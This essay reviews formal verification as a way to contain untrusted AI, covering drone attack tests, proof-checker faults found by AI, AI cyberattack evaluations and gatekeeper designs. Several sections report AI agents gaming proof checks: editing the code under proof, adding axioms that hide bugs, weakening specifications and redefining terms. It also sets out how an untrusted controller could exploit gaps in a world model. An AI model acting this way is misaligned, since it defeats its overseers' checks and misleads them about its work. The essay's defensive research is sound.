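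### Attacks on a drone and a helicopter

Ordinary use doesn't show whether a proof stops someone who is trying to break in. DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for a direct test in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how research teams first tried their methods on an open-source vehicle and then moved them to a restricted one. The aircraft team had a commercially available quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. The programme also included cars.

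DARPA began by giving professional attackers six weeks with the unmodified vehicles and all their documentation and source code. The attackers found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the aircraft themselves.

The researchers then replaced much of the quadcopter's software, rewriting the flight control and communication code in a new language that rules out memory errors. They ended up with about 80,000 lines of what they called high-assurance code. They proved that the software as a whole has no memory errors, that it discards every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials, and that every valid message it receives eventually reaches the motor controller. These properties don't guarantee that the quadcopter flies well or avoids obstacles. The attackers got another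 six weeks, again with the source code, and could not break in by radio.

The researchers made the attackers' task easier in the second round. The quadcopter now had two computers, and the one that communicated with the ground ran seL4, which divided it into two compartments. One held the verified code. The other held unverified software, Linux and a camera application, because manufacturers can rarely replace all their software. The researchers gave the attackers full administrator rights in the Linux compartment. The attackers destroyed the camera application, once while the quadcopter was in the air, but could not get out of the compartment or disturb the flight. Boeing's engineers set up the helicopter in a similar way, and it also withstood the attack.

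The programme's last phase added a verified geofence to the helicopter. This monitor overrides other software if the aircraft is about to leave a permitted area. In a demonstration, neither malware from a disloyal maintenance worker nor malware preinstalled on a camera could make the helicopter leave that area.

The setup in these later tests is close to the design that guaranteed-safe AI relies on. The Linux compartment contained an adversary who had full knowledge of the system and could do anything inside the compartment, and the vehicle's safety did not depend on what the adversary chose to run. This is encouraging for using proofs to contain untrusted software.

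DARPA assumed in its tests that the hardware was correct and ruled out attacks that needed physical access. The proofs did not cover radio jamming, which can still stop messages from arriving. The programme did not test a comparison vehicle whose software equally skilled engineers had rewritten without proofs, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the proofs and how much from replacing an original design that had no security. The account comes partly from DARPA's own staff, and the attackers' failed attempts spanned only a few six-week periods.

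### Random programs against C compilers

A 2011 compiler study, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, does include a comparison. Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. When one compiler's output differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. The difficult part was generating programs with only one correct output, because the C standard lists 191 kinds of operation whose result is undefined.

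"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that led to more than 325 bug reports to the developers of 11 compilers, including 202 for LLVM and 79 for GCC, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler tested, including CompCert, which has a correctness proof in Coq, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

Yang and colleagues found six mistranslations in CompCert's front end, which prepares the source text for the verified stages and had no proof at the time. One caused the compiled program to return "false" instead of "true" when comparing −1 with a value of 0 or 1. Two further errors came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. The compiler produced instructions to reserve 44,432 bytes of memory, but the field for that number was too small to hold it. The proof permitted this because the model omitted the field's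 size limit. This is a small example of the model gap, and it was harmless because the assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the instructions.

CompCert's main developer extended the proof to some of the front-end code, partly in response to these reports. The researchers then spent about six CPU-years testing CompCert and found no mistranslation in the version under development in early 2011. They found mistranslations in every other compiler they tested. Many of the other compilers' errors were in the optimisation stages, which rewrite a program to make it faster, but the researchers found none in CompCert's verified optimisation stages.

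Testing also improved GCC, whose developers fixed most of the bugs that Csmith found. In a later run of a million random programs, GCC mistranslated one and CompCert none, and in another million neither mistranslated any. Testing had almost closed the gap, at least for the kinds of program that Csmith could generate. In 2011 Csmith could not generate programs with text strings or decimal arithmetic, among other things. A proof also covers programs that no tester has thought to generate, which matters more when someone is deliberately looking for such programs.

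CompCert also took less effort to verify than seL4. Its code and proof together came to about 42,000 lines and took three person-years. Fisher and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a compiler is easier to specify. A compiler is correct if its output means the same as its input, but nobody can describe a correct operating-system kernel so briefly. If this is right, the effort of verification depends heavily on how easily people can write down what they want, and not just on the length of the program.

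### Distributed systems and the edges of a proof

Distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate by exchanging messages, depend on more unverified components than a compiler does, since the network, disks and operating system must all behave as the proof assumes. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested three such systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar.

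They found 16 bugs, none of them in the proved protocols. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved program to the operating system and the network, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong answers, and some invalidated the proofs' guarantees.

This fits the prediction exactly, but it is not very reassuring, because a fault on the unproved side can still crash a server. The study does make the remaining work more manageable by showing where to test. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit to test those places, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

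### Flaws that AI found in 2026

By 2026, AI could attack verified software as well as help write it. In April, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described an experiment on lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip and proved it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that, for any data under a gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing returns the original. On its own, this theorem would also hold for a "compressor" that left the data unchanged. lean-zip has further proofs about the compression method, but readers have to check what the theorems state before relying on them.

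The experimenter removed the theorems and documentation from lean-zip, so that Claude would not give up if it learned that the code had a proof, and then had Claude attack the code. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of altered inputs and detect failures. After about 19 hours and almost 106 million runs, it had found no memory errors in the verified code. It had found two flaws elsewhere. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which had no proofs. That part did not check the sizes stated in a file, so a 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes could crash the program.

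The second flaw was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes of memory. In 64-bit arithmetic, sums wrap round to zero at 2⁶⁴, so for n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 the result was 23. The program would then try to read a vast amount of data into 23 bytes. Only 24 of the 2⁶⁴ possible values of n cause the sum to wrap, so random testing would hit one about once in 10¹⁸ tries. An attacker who has read the code can choose one immediately, so passing many random tests is weak evidence that software is safe from attack.

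Faults in Lean's proof-checking kernel are more worrying for provable-safety research. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it, although it was invalid. According to Lean's release notes (Lean, 2026), the kernel failed to check part of certain definitions, so a malicious program could get any statement accepted, true or false. The attack worked even against the procedure that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources. The developers produced a fix within an hour of receiving the report.

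The false disproof also passed a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independently written checker, because that version had an unrelated fault. skybrian quotes the developers' account in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Kumar believed it was a coincidence that both checkers accepted the disproof, but could not rule out that the AI had seen a recent report of the nanoda fault.

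Earlier in July, before the Collatz disproof, Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find another kernel fault, though Lean's developers said the recommended procedure already protected against it. In September, they announced fixes for three more flaws that made it possible to prove a falsehood, two in the kernel and one in the runtime. OpenAI's internal models had found all three.

That month, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) also reported a fault outside the kernel. For certain inputs, Lean's logical definition of a text operation and the compiled code gave different answers. The security company used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The trick needs an option that lets a proof rely on the results of compiled code, and Lean's list of a proof's assumptions shows when that option has been used.

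These episodes qualify the claim that a false theorem can't pass even if everything outside the kernel is faulty or malicious, which is true only if the kernel itself is correct. Faults like these are not new. Coq has averaged about one critical bug a year. Lean's developers point out that the faults they fixed in September require deliberately constructed input, so they pose little danger to people checking their own work. But a gatekeeper would check proofs from a powerful AI that nobody trusts, which is when these faults matter most.

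Several independent checkers would help, but less than multiplying their error rates suggests, because real checkers can share mistakes. If a false proof had a 1% chance of passing each of two unrelated checkers, it would pass both one time in 10,000. But nanoda also accepted one of September's false proofs. A third checker, lean4lean, probably lacks that fault, but it had the one behind the Collatz disproof because its developers had copied that part of the design from the official kernel. A much smaller checker, such as the 300-line Metamath program that Tegmark and Omohundro cite, leaves less room for errors of this kind.

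### Are human attackers still enough?

The HACMS tests relied on human experts who had six weeks and the source code. That is no longer a sufficient test for software that has to withstand the AI of late 2026. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on real software and hardware in which the company had planted no flaws. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 39% of the challenges rated "hard", compared with 17% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "elite". OpenAI found that during a test on known flaws in V8, Google's JavaScript engine, Astra discovered two unknown flaws and used them in an attack.

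The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network without help. Its earlier networks contained deliberately placed weaknesses and had no defenders. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of these networks, "The Last Ones", and that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes a much harder test by the institute, on a hardened network with no planted route in. Both models compromised the network in every completed run, and the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168 per attempt. However, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

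Hardening a network means closing known weaknesses and removing whatever it doesn't need, which doesn't prove that no weakness of a certain kind remains. The result is therefore evidence about the strength of attackers, not about verified software. If a drone provably discards every message without valid credentials, a cleverer attacker does not weaken the proof, but the older tests become weaker evidence for the assumptions behind it. When human experts failed to break in during six weeks of trying, this suggested that the hardware and the unverified code had no flaw they could easily reach. It suggests much less about what an AI could reach if it can try thousands of approaches and do original security research.

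Researchers could repeat the HACMS attacks with current models at modest cost, since the code for both seL4 and the quadcopter is public. The lean-zip experiment took one person a weekend, and ARIA's programme planned a track for adversarial evaluation. To make such a test a milestone, the organisers would need to announce in advance the budget, the attackers' access and the definition of a break-in. A successful attack through the boot code or a timing leak would be consistent with past results and show the developers what to verify next. If an AI made the verified part of seL4 depart from its specification while every listed assumption held, that would be the first known case since 2009 and much stronger evidence against relying on proofs.

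## How much verified software can AI now produce?

The proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years, an effort few software teams could afford. By late 2026, AI agents could write proofs on that scale in months, with a couple of researchers directing them. What AI can do alone depends on whether people give it a finished program, a formal specification, or only a description in English.

### The write-and-check loop

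In the most studied setting, a person supplies a formal specification, and the AI writes a program together with a proof that the program meets it. A checker accepts the pair or returns error messages about the steps it could not confirm. The AI then revises the program, the proof or both until the checker accepts them or the attempts run out. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) calls this "vericoding" and contrasts it with "vibe coding", in which people describe a program in ordinary language and get code that may contain bugs.

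Suppose the specification for a sorting function requires only that no number in the output be larger than the next one. The AI can write a function that ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no numbers in the wrong order, so the proof is trivial and the checker accepts it.

The specification must therefore also require the output to contain the same elements as the input, with the same number of copies of each. Without the requirement on copies, a function could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and still meet the specification.

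With both requirements in place, the AI might write an insertion sort, which takes numbers from the input one at a time and puts each in its proper place in a growing list. For the input 3, 1, 2, the list is first [3], then [1, 3], then [1, 2, 3]. To prove that this works for inputs of every length, the AI needs a loop invariant, a statement that stays true after each pass through the loop. Suppose it first proposes "the growing list is sorted". The checker can then verify the ordering requirement but not the one about elements, so the AI adds "and contains exactly the numbers taken so far, including duplicates". Both parts hold at the start, when the list is empty, and each insertion preserves them. Once the program has taken every number, they imply the two requirements, and the checker accepts the proof.

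The specification still omits speed, so the checker accepts both slow and fast sorting methods. An insertion sort can need about 500 billion comparisons to sort a million numbers, while better methods need about 20 million.

### What the 2025 benchmark measured

Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications, drawing on existing verification problems, programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical software. The collection included 7,141 specifications for Lean, 3,029 for Dafny (a programming language with a built-in verifier) and 2,334 for Verus (a tool that verifies programs written in Rust). AI models translated many specifications from one language to another, and about half of the collection was new. For most tasks, the researchers then gave nine off-the-shelf models five attempts each.

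| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Rust, with Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

The figures in the last column are better known, but someone using only one model would have solved far fewer tasks. The Lean figures also exclude about 4,000 tasks with weaker specifications, of which the models together solved 42%.

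Dafny uses an automatic solver for much of the reasoning, so the AI mainly has to supply invariants and other hints. In Lean, the AI must write more of the proof, and Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the models had learned Lean mostly from mathematics. Verus programs must handle machine-level details, such as numbers too large for the space that holds them.

Solutions were typically shorter than 100 lines. In a random sample of successes, the researchers judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated. The scores therefore measure how often a model met the specification it received, which was not always the intended one.

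The same paper reports a rise from 68% to 96% on DafnyBench, an easier benchmark of 782 programs that already have code and specifications. The AI only has to restore the hints that the verifier needs. The 68% was the best single model's score in June 2024, whereas the 96% again counts every program that at least one model verified. The best single model in 2025 scored 89%, a gain of 21 percentage points rather than 28. Tegmark, a co-author of the benchmark, gives the two figures in the talk *Provably Safe AI* without mentioning this difference.

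### Higher scores in 2026

By June 2026 a single system could verify 92.7% of DafnyBench. The system, described in *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026), runs Gemini 3.1 Pro in a write-and-check loop with a memory of its earlier attempts. The same model verified 68.5% in one attempt, and most of the gain from the loop came in the first five rounds.

They also tried 250 competition problems for which the AI had to write the program as well. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 11.6% in one attempt, while AxDafny reached 56.4% overall and 28% on the hardest problems. The researchers then ran the verified solutions to the easy and medium problems on the competition's tests. Of 127 programs, 38 passed, 83 took too long, 6 used too much memory, and none gave a wrong answer. Some of the slowness came from translating Dafny into Python, but the specifications also didn't require efficiency, so the AI could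 choose slow programs that were easier to prove correct.

Larger software adds the problem of keeping many proofs consistent. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 multi-file projects with 2,705 specifications and 90 minutes for each project. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects. *Vero* counts a project as solved only if the agent proves every specification, because a single unproved one can hide a bug. The unproved specifications usually depended on a few general facts about the whole project that the agent had failed to find.

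Agents now do better when the code already exists, even on parts of large projects. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, Lwin (2026) tested agents on 100 proof tasks from 11 software projects. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex solved between 93 and 100 without special tools. With added tools for searching the project and a second AI to review each proof, they solved all 100 with every model tried, for between $62 and $350 in total. GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 70 in a different agent, OpenCode, so results depend heavily on the software around the model.

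Lwin also applied a stricter rule, under which proofs could assume only Lean's three standard axioms. Claude Code and Codex then scored between 82 and 96. Some of the original projects rely on unproved assumptions, so proofs that build on those projects do too. These 100 tasks no longer distinguish between the best agents. Vero still did in August, but it tested models older than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so 27 of 43 is probably a low estimate for December 2026.

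### An operating system verified in 102 days

The largest AI-assisted software proof among these projects is for xv6, a small Unix-like operating system that MIT uses for teaching. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) had Claude Code agents verify its 6,657-line kernel, which was not designed for verification. The proof covers the exact machine code running on several processors at once, with interrupts, disk transfers and power failures. It also covers several ordinary programs. The proof implies, for example, that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a list of permitted errors.

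The project took 102 days, including building the verification framework, which is little more than half a person-year even if both authors worked on nothing else. The agents wrote about 1.27 million lines of proof, or 190 for every line of the kernel, compared with 27 for seL4. Part of the difference comes from the machine-level detail and the extra programs. Proof length matters less than it once did because nobody has to read the proof, and a 24-core machine can rebuild and check everything in about 81 minutes.

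The effort needed to maintain proofs fell even more. A modest addition to seL4 had required about a person-year of proof repairs. Each change to xv6 altered the compiled code throughout, but an agent repaired the proofs within several hours. Most of these changes were small bug fixes, so the comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, but a proof is far more useful when people can keep it up to date as the software changes.

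The researchers still did much of the design. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper. The agents were good at proving a clearly stated property but poor at choosing the concepts needed to state it. For the file system, the agents reasoned about the raw contents of disk blocks until the researchers made them define files and directories. Several times, an agent spent days producing lemmas without getting closer to the goal, and the researchers discarded its work and started again with a more precise request.

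Verification exposed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel. It also exposed an error in the official model of the RISC-V processor, which let one core accidentally restore access to a memory page just after another core had revoked it. Attempting the proof helped narrow the model gap in this case, but only because a property that should have held turned out to be unprovable.

The theorem does not guarantee that the system will ever respond. A computer that printed nothing would satisfy it, so the researchers also ran xv6 to check that it works. The theorem also does not rule out secret data leaking from one process to another. It depends on the processor model and on the researchers' models of memory and devices, which they compared with real hardware and emulators on selected tests. Linux, the subject of one of Irving's forecasts, is thousands of times larger than xv6.

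### Cryptography and Signal

Cryptographic software suits verification well because public standards already specify what much of it must compute. Microsoft Research's *How Rust, Lean, Aeneas, and AI agents are helping scale formal verification* announced verified Rust code for Microsoft's cryptographic library, SymCrypt. The code implements SHA-3, which computes digital fingerprints of data, and ML-KEM, a key-agreement method that should resist attacks by quantum computers. AI agents help write the Lean proofs.

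The work on Signal now has a more specific target than the "verified messaging app" Tegmark described. In April 2026, Signal, Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation and the organisation that develops Lean announced "Signal Shot". According to *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), the project aims to verify the Signal protocol and its Rust implementation, which protect the messages of more than 100 million people. *Software Verification in Lean* (Bhargavan, 2026) calls it a challenge to the community. The announcement did not include a finished proof.

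Some of the groundwork already exists. The Beneficial AI Foundation's *Formally Verifying* describes work with Verus on curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library used by Signal and the anonymity network Tor. Tegmark's (2026) slides on this work describe software that links each Rust function to its Lean proof and lists every axiom and unfinished proof, with the reason for each. Outsiders could then see how much of "verified Signal" they still have to take on trust.

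The verification company Cryspen has also worked with Signal. Its *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes a collaboration on a newer protocol, from design to code. But in February 2026 Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of Cryspen, reported serious flaws in hpke-rs, an encryption library that Signal's code depends on. A proof of the protocol would not protect users from such flaws unless it also covered the library.

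### Proving theorems and specifying programs

AI has also become much better at proving mathematical theorems when someone else has already written the statement. Bursuc and colleagues note that by August 2025 the AI system Seed-Prover had solved more than half of PutnamBench, a collection of formalised problems from a competition for university students.

In October 2026, Lwin reported that Claude Opus 5 had proved all 672 problems in the Lean version, at an average cost of $4.72 each. Where a problem required finding an answer, the AI was given the answer and only had to prove it was correct. The xv6 proof, which has more than a million lines, shows that length alone is no longer a barrier.

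This does not mean that AI could verify any program. In mathematics, a statement can be short even when its proof is long. Miranda (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem in *Asking the Right Question* and explains that people therefore check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, while a computer checks the proof. Miranda adds that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof.

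For a program, people often have to write the statement to be proved from scratch, and it can be long. The xv6 theorem about what appears on the screen rests on 4,627 lines of definitions, plus about 21,000 lines for the processor model. Unlike a theorem about numbers, a statement about a program also has to match how a physical computer behaves. A sorting function can be proved correct and still be too slow to use. The PutnamBench results are therefore strong evidence that AI can supply difficult proofs, but weak evidence that it can write specifications or world models.

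### Is a proof checker harder to game than tests?

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that feedback from a trusted proof checker is "much harder" for an AI to "reward hack" than tests, because a proof must cover every case. Reward hacking means exploiting the way people measure success instead of doing the task. For example, if people test a sorting function on ten lists, an AI can pass by storing the ten answers, but no stored table can be proved to sort lists of every length.

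*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) provides formal specifications for 500 real bug reports and feature requests from ordinary software. Claude Opus 4.8 produced many fixes that passed every hidden test, but about a quarter of them still failed on some input.

However, a checker confirms only the statement it is given, under the assumptions it is given, and agents have tampered with both. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to prove a function in the file system, it changed the kernel's code and added an axiom that hid a bug the agent had not noticed. Early in the project, agents also changed functions' specifications to make the proofs easier. *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that agents tried to modify developers' assertions even though this was prohibited. In Vero, the graders rejected the best agent's attempt as cheating for 14% of the specifications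 it failed to prove.

An agent can even change what a theorem means without editing its text, by redefining a word the theorem uses. Lwin gives the example of "greatest". The greatest element of a set must belong to the set and be at least as large as every other member. If an agent redefines the word to mean only "belongs to the set", it can prove that 1 is the greatest element of the set {1, 2, 3}.

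Organisers can block most of these tricks without understanding the proof. Vero's graders copy only the agent's permitted work into a clean version of the project and reject any axiom not on an approved list. Lwin's framework also compares the final statement with the original and looks for redefined names. In the xv6 project, the specifications of individual functions had to fit together to prove one theorem about the whole system, so an agent that weakened one specification would usually cause a failure elsewhere.

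This protection did not catch everything. The researchers' theorem about surviving crashes was empty because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so there was never any saved work to lose. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that nobody had read in full. The researchers found out only near the end of the project, when they asked an agent whether all the unfinished work was complete.

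People make similar mistakes without any AI. In another report on Cryspen's software, Symbolic Software (2026) found that the proofs for a digital-signature library described some processor instructions incorrectly. This made some of the axioms false, and anything can be proved from a false axiom. Cryspen later fixed two other errors from the same report, which lends Symbolic Software some credibility.

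The checker may also be faulty, as the false proof of the Collatz conjecture showed for Lean. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* reports that a search of other verification tools using an AI model found confirmed faults in Rocq, Verus, Kani and z3, but none in ACL2.

Dalrymple's claim is right when people fix the statement in advance, control the axioms and use a sound checker. Even then, a checker will accept a sorting function that returns an empty list if the specification is too weak to rule it out. Bursuc and colleagues saw models give trivial solutions when specifications allowed them. Training an AI to satisfy a checker would also reward such solutions, so the quality of the specifications matters more as the AI gets better at meeting them.

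### Getting from intentions to specifications

Lahiri's *Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that translating what people want into specifications a computer can check is now the main obstacle to reliable AI-written software. For example, a user who asks for a program to "remove duplicates" from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 might want 1, 2, 3, 4, or might want only the numbers that appear once, 1, 3, 4. Proving that the program does one does not help a user who wanted the other. For Lahiri, the central difficulty is that only the user can say whether a specification is correct.

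Even experts can miss gaps in a specification. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the elements that two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", even though an empty list always satisfies it. The corrected version also requires every shared element to appear in the result.

Lahiri's method for finding such gaps takes a correct example, alters the output and counts how many altered versions the specification rejects. For the sorting function, a correct example is the input [3, 1, 3] with the output [1, 3, 3]. Three altered outputs could be the empty list, [1, 3] and [3, 1, 3]. The specification that requires only sorted order rejects only [3, 1, 3]. Requiring the same numbers to appear also rules out the empty list, and requiring the same number of copies of each rules out all three.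 The method takes few resources and doesn't need a finished program, but it can find only the gaps that the altered examples reveal.

Another approach is to ask users about the cases where the AI is most likely to have misunderstood them. TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, this raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The result is promising, but the study was small and used short benchmark problems, so it provides little evidence about whether the approach would work for an operating system or a power grid.

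Ma and colleagues tested whether specifications help AI fix software. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 95% of 500 real issues when given a correct specification, up from 85% without one. When it wrote its own specifications, it did no better than with none, and only 56% of them passed an audit by other AI models. Most of those that failed covered only part of the required behaviour. The AI that wrote the correct specifications had seen the real fix and the hidden tests, which a working developer would not have. The 95% therefore shows what is possible with a nearly ideal specification. The 56% pass rate is a better guide to the quality of specifications AI could supply unaided.

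### What should funders pay for?

This affects how to spend money on defending software against AI-driven attacks. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* urges philanthropists to fund verification, but calls it "foolish" to pay a few companies to generate verified replacements for popular open-source software, whose purposes are often undocumented. It proposes training specialists in many countries and placing them with organisations that run critical systems. Other proposals include libraries of reusable specifications and rewards for finding faults in proof checkers.

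Adam Chlipala, a formal-methods researcher, replied that recovering the undocumented purposes of old software will not matter much in the long term. Chlipala's example is a nuclear power plant's control software, whose original designers may no longer be available to explain it. Future AI could redesign the whole plant around the simpler aim of producing electricity safely, instead of reconstructing the requirements for that one component. A mistake in a component's specification would then show up when the AI tried to prove something about the whole plant.

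The xv6 proof supports this for software, since its theorem about the whole system exposed mistakes in inner specifications. But while "producing electricity safely" is easy to say in English, a formal version would need models of the reactor, the grid and the operators. The post's writer also expects the attacks within a few years, and rebuilding plants would take far longer. For those years, the case for specialists who can work with existing systems is stronger.

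Another commenter suggested verifying a narrow property that does not depend on everything old software is meant to do, such as "no program in the sandbox can write to any file outside of it". Kaashoek and Zeldovich have already proved a similar property on a small scale. They added a sandbox to xv6 in which a user can run any unverified program, and proved that the program cannot change any files except those it has already been given open access to.

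## How can a proof keep an untrusted controller within safe limits?

The sandbox that Kaashoek and Zeldovich added to xv6 blocks forbidden operations, such as writing to a file the program may not modify. In a cyber-physical system, where software senses and acts on physical processes, doing nothing can itself be dangerous, so the proof also has to cover what happens after the system blocks an action.

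The usual solution is the simplex architecture. It pairs an advanced controller, which performs well but is unverified, with a simpler backup controller. A gatekeeper passes on the advanced controller's commands as long as they leave the system in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the backup can keep it safe. Otherwise the backup takes over.

### A vessel that must not exceed 80 °C

Suppose a laboratory vessel must stay at or below 80 °C. At each step its temperature T changes by the controller's action a, plus a disturbance of at most 1 degree in either direction. The backup cools the vessel by 3 degrees per step.

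Even with the worst disturbance, the backup lowers the temperature by 2 degrees per step, so every temperature up to 80 is recoverable. The gatekeeper therefore only has to make sure that the next action can't take the vessel above 80. The next temperature is at most T + a + 1, so the gatekeeper accepts the action if T + a ≤ 79 and uses the backup otherwise.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the temperature is at most 80 now. If the gatekeeper accepts the action, the next temperature is at most 79 + 1 = 80. If it refuses, the next temperature is at most 80 − 3 + 1 = 78. So a vessel that starts at or below 80 stays there at every later step.

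At 76 °C, the gatekeeper accepts an action of +3, which leads to a temperature between 78 and 80 °C. It refuses +5, and the backup instead takes the vessel to between 72 and 74 °C. As with the heated tank, the proof doesn't depend on how the controller chose its action, so it holds even for an AI that is trying to overheat the vessel.

Real equipment often responds more slowly. If the cooling took one step to start, a vessel at 80 could reach 81 before cooling began. Only temperatures up to 79 would then be recoverable, so the gatekeeper's rule would have to use 78 instead of 79.

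### When nobody has verified the backup either

The original simplex design needs a verified backup controller, which is hard to build when the physics is complicated. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. In this version, the backup controller proposes a plan at every step that begins with the advanced controller's command and continues with commands that bring the system to a state where it can stay.

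The gatekeeper checks the plan against the world model. If the plan is safe, the gatekeeper carries out the first command and stores the rest. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the gatekeeper carries out the next command from its stored plan. By induction, it always has a safe plan, because it starts with one and replaces it only with another that has passed the check. This proof holds even if both controllers are faulty.

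For the vessel at 76 °C, one plan might be "+3, then −3 repeatedly". The highest temperatures the vessel could reach at each step are 80, 78, 76 and so on, so the gatekeeper accepts the plan. The gatekeeper rejects "+5, then −3 repeatedly" because the vessel could reach 82 at the first step.

A plan must end in a state the system can maintain indefinitely. A car can stop at the roadside, and fast aircraft can fly in circles that don't cross. Mehmood and colleagues simulated F-16s whose neural-network controllers sometimes steered them into collisions. With the gatekeeper, 15 aircraft crossed the same circle and stayed 1,500 feet apart.

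Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* uses this design to answer the objection that proofs about complex systems can cover only short periods. The gatekeeper needs to check only about two steps ahead, as long as the backup can recover from there. Repeating a one-step check, for example, keeps the vessel safe indefinitely. But the argument depends on having a safe place to wait, and a surgical robot halfway through an operation has no obvious one.

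### A disturbance the model left out

If the true disturbance reaches +4, the gatekeeper still accepts +3 at 76 °C, and the vessel reaches 76 + 3 + 4 = 83 °C. The backup then takes over, but it cools the vessel by only 3 °C per step, so if the disturbance stays at +4, the vessel gets 1 °C hotter at every step.

The engineers could have added a 3-degree margin by accepting only actions with T + a ≤ 76. The table shows what happens if the advanced controller raises the temperature as far as the rule allows and the disturbance then stays at +4.

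| Rule | Backup cools by | After the accepted action | One step later | Two steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T + a ≤ 79 | 3 | 83 | 84 | 85 |
| T + a ≤ 79 | 4 | 83 | 83 | 83 |
| T + a ≤ 76 | 3 | 80 | 81 | 82 |
| T + a ≤ 76 | 4 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

With the margin, the vessel survives the first surprise, but it fails at the next step unless the backup cools it by at least 4 degrees. With the weaker backup, each extra degree of margin only delays the failure by one step.

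A runtime monitor can detect the surprise by comparing what happens with what the world model predicted. It subtracts the action from the measured change, here 83 − 76 − 3 = 4, and raises an alarm because the result is outside the range from −1 to 1. But the vessel is already at 83 when the alarm comes. With the margin, the alarm comes at 80, which is early enough only if the backup is strong enough. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) argues more generally that runtime assurance needs a backup and a condition for switching to it, as well as an alarm.

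An alarm is more useful when the system is far from its limit. If the same disturbance first appeared at 60 °C with no heating, the vessel would reach 64 °C, and even the weaker backup would keep it at or below 80 °C for another 16 steps. Someone could use that time to cut the power.

Model errors can do more harm when the controller is an untrusted AI. An ordinary controller might spend most of its time around 60 degrees, where these errors matter little. An AI trying to overheat the vessel could keep it as close to 80 degrees as the rule allows and wait for a disturbance the model omits. Years of safe operation with ordinary controllers would therefore be weak evidence that the margin was large enough for such an AI.

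### How much performance caution costs

A gatekeeper that refuses every command is safe but useless. Mehmood and colleagues also proved that the advanced controller keeps full control when all its commands are recoverable, the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the gatekeeper accepts every safe plan. In practice, limited computing time makes the last two conditions hard to meet.

A rule that uses only the current state needs almost no computation. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the common technique of shrinking the recoverable region by the furthest the system could move in one step. If the vessel's controller can heat by at most 5 degrees per step, the temperature can rise by at most 6, so the backup takes over above 74. However, at 76 this rule would block the harmless command to heat by 3 degrees. Checking whole plans during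 operation permits more actions, but a small onboard computer may not finish in time, as *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out.

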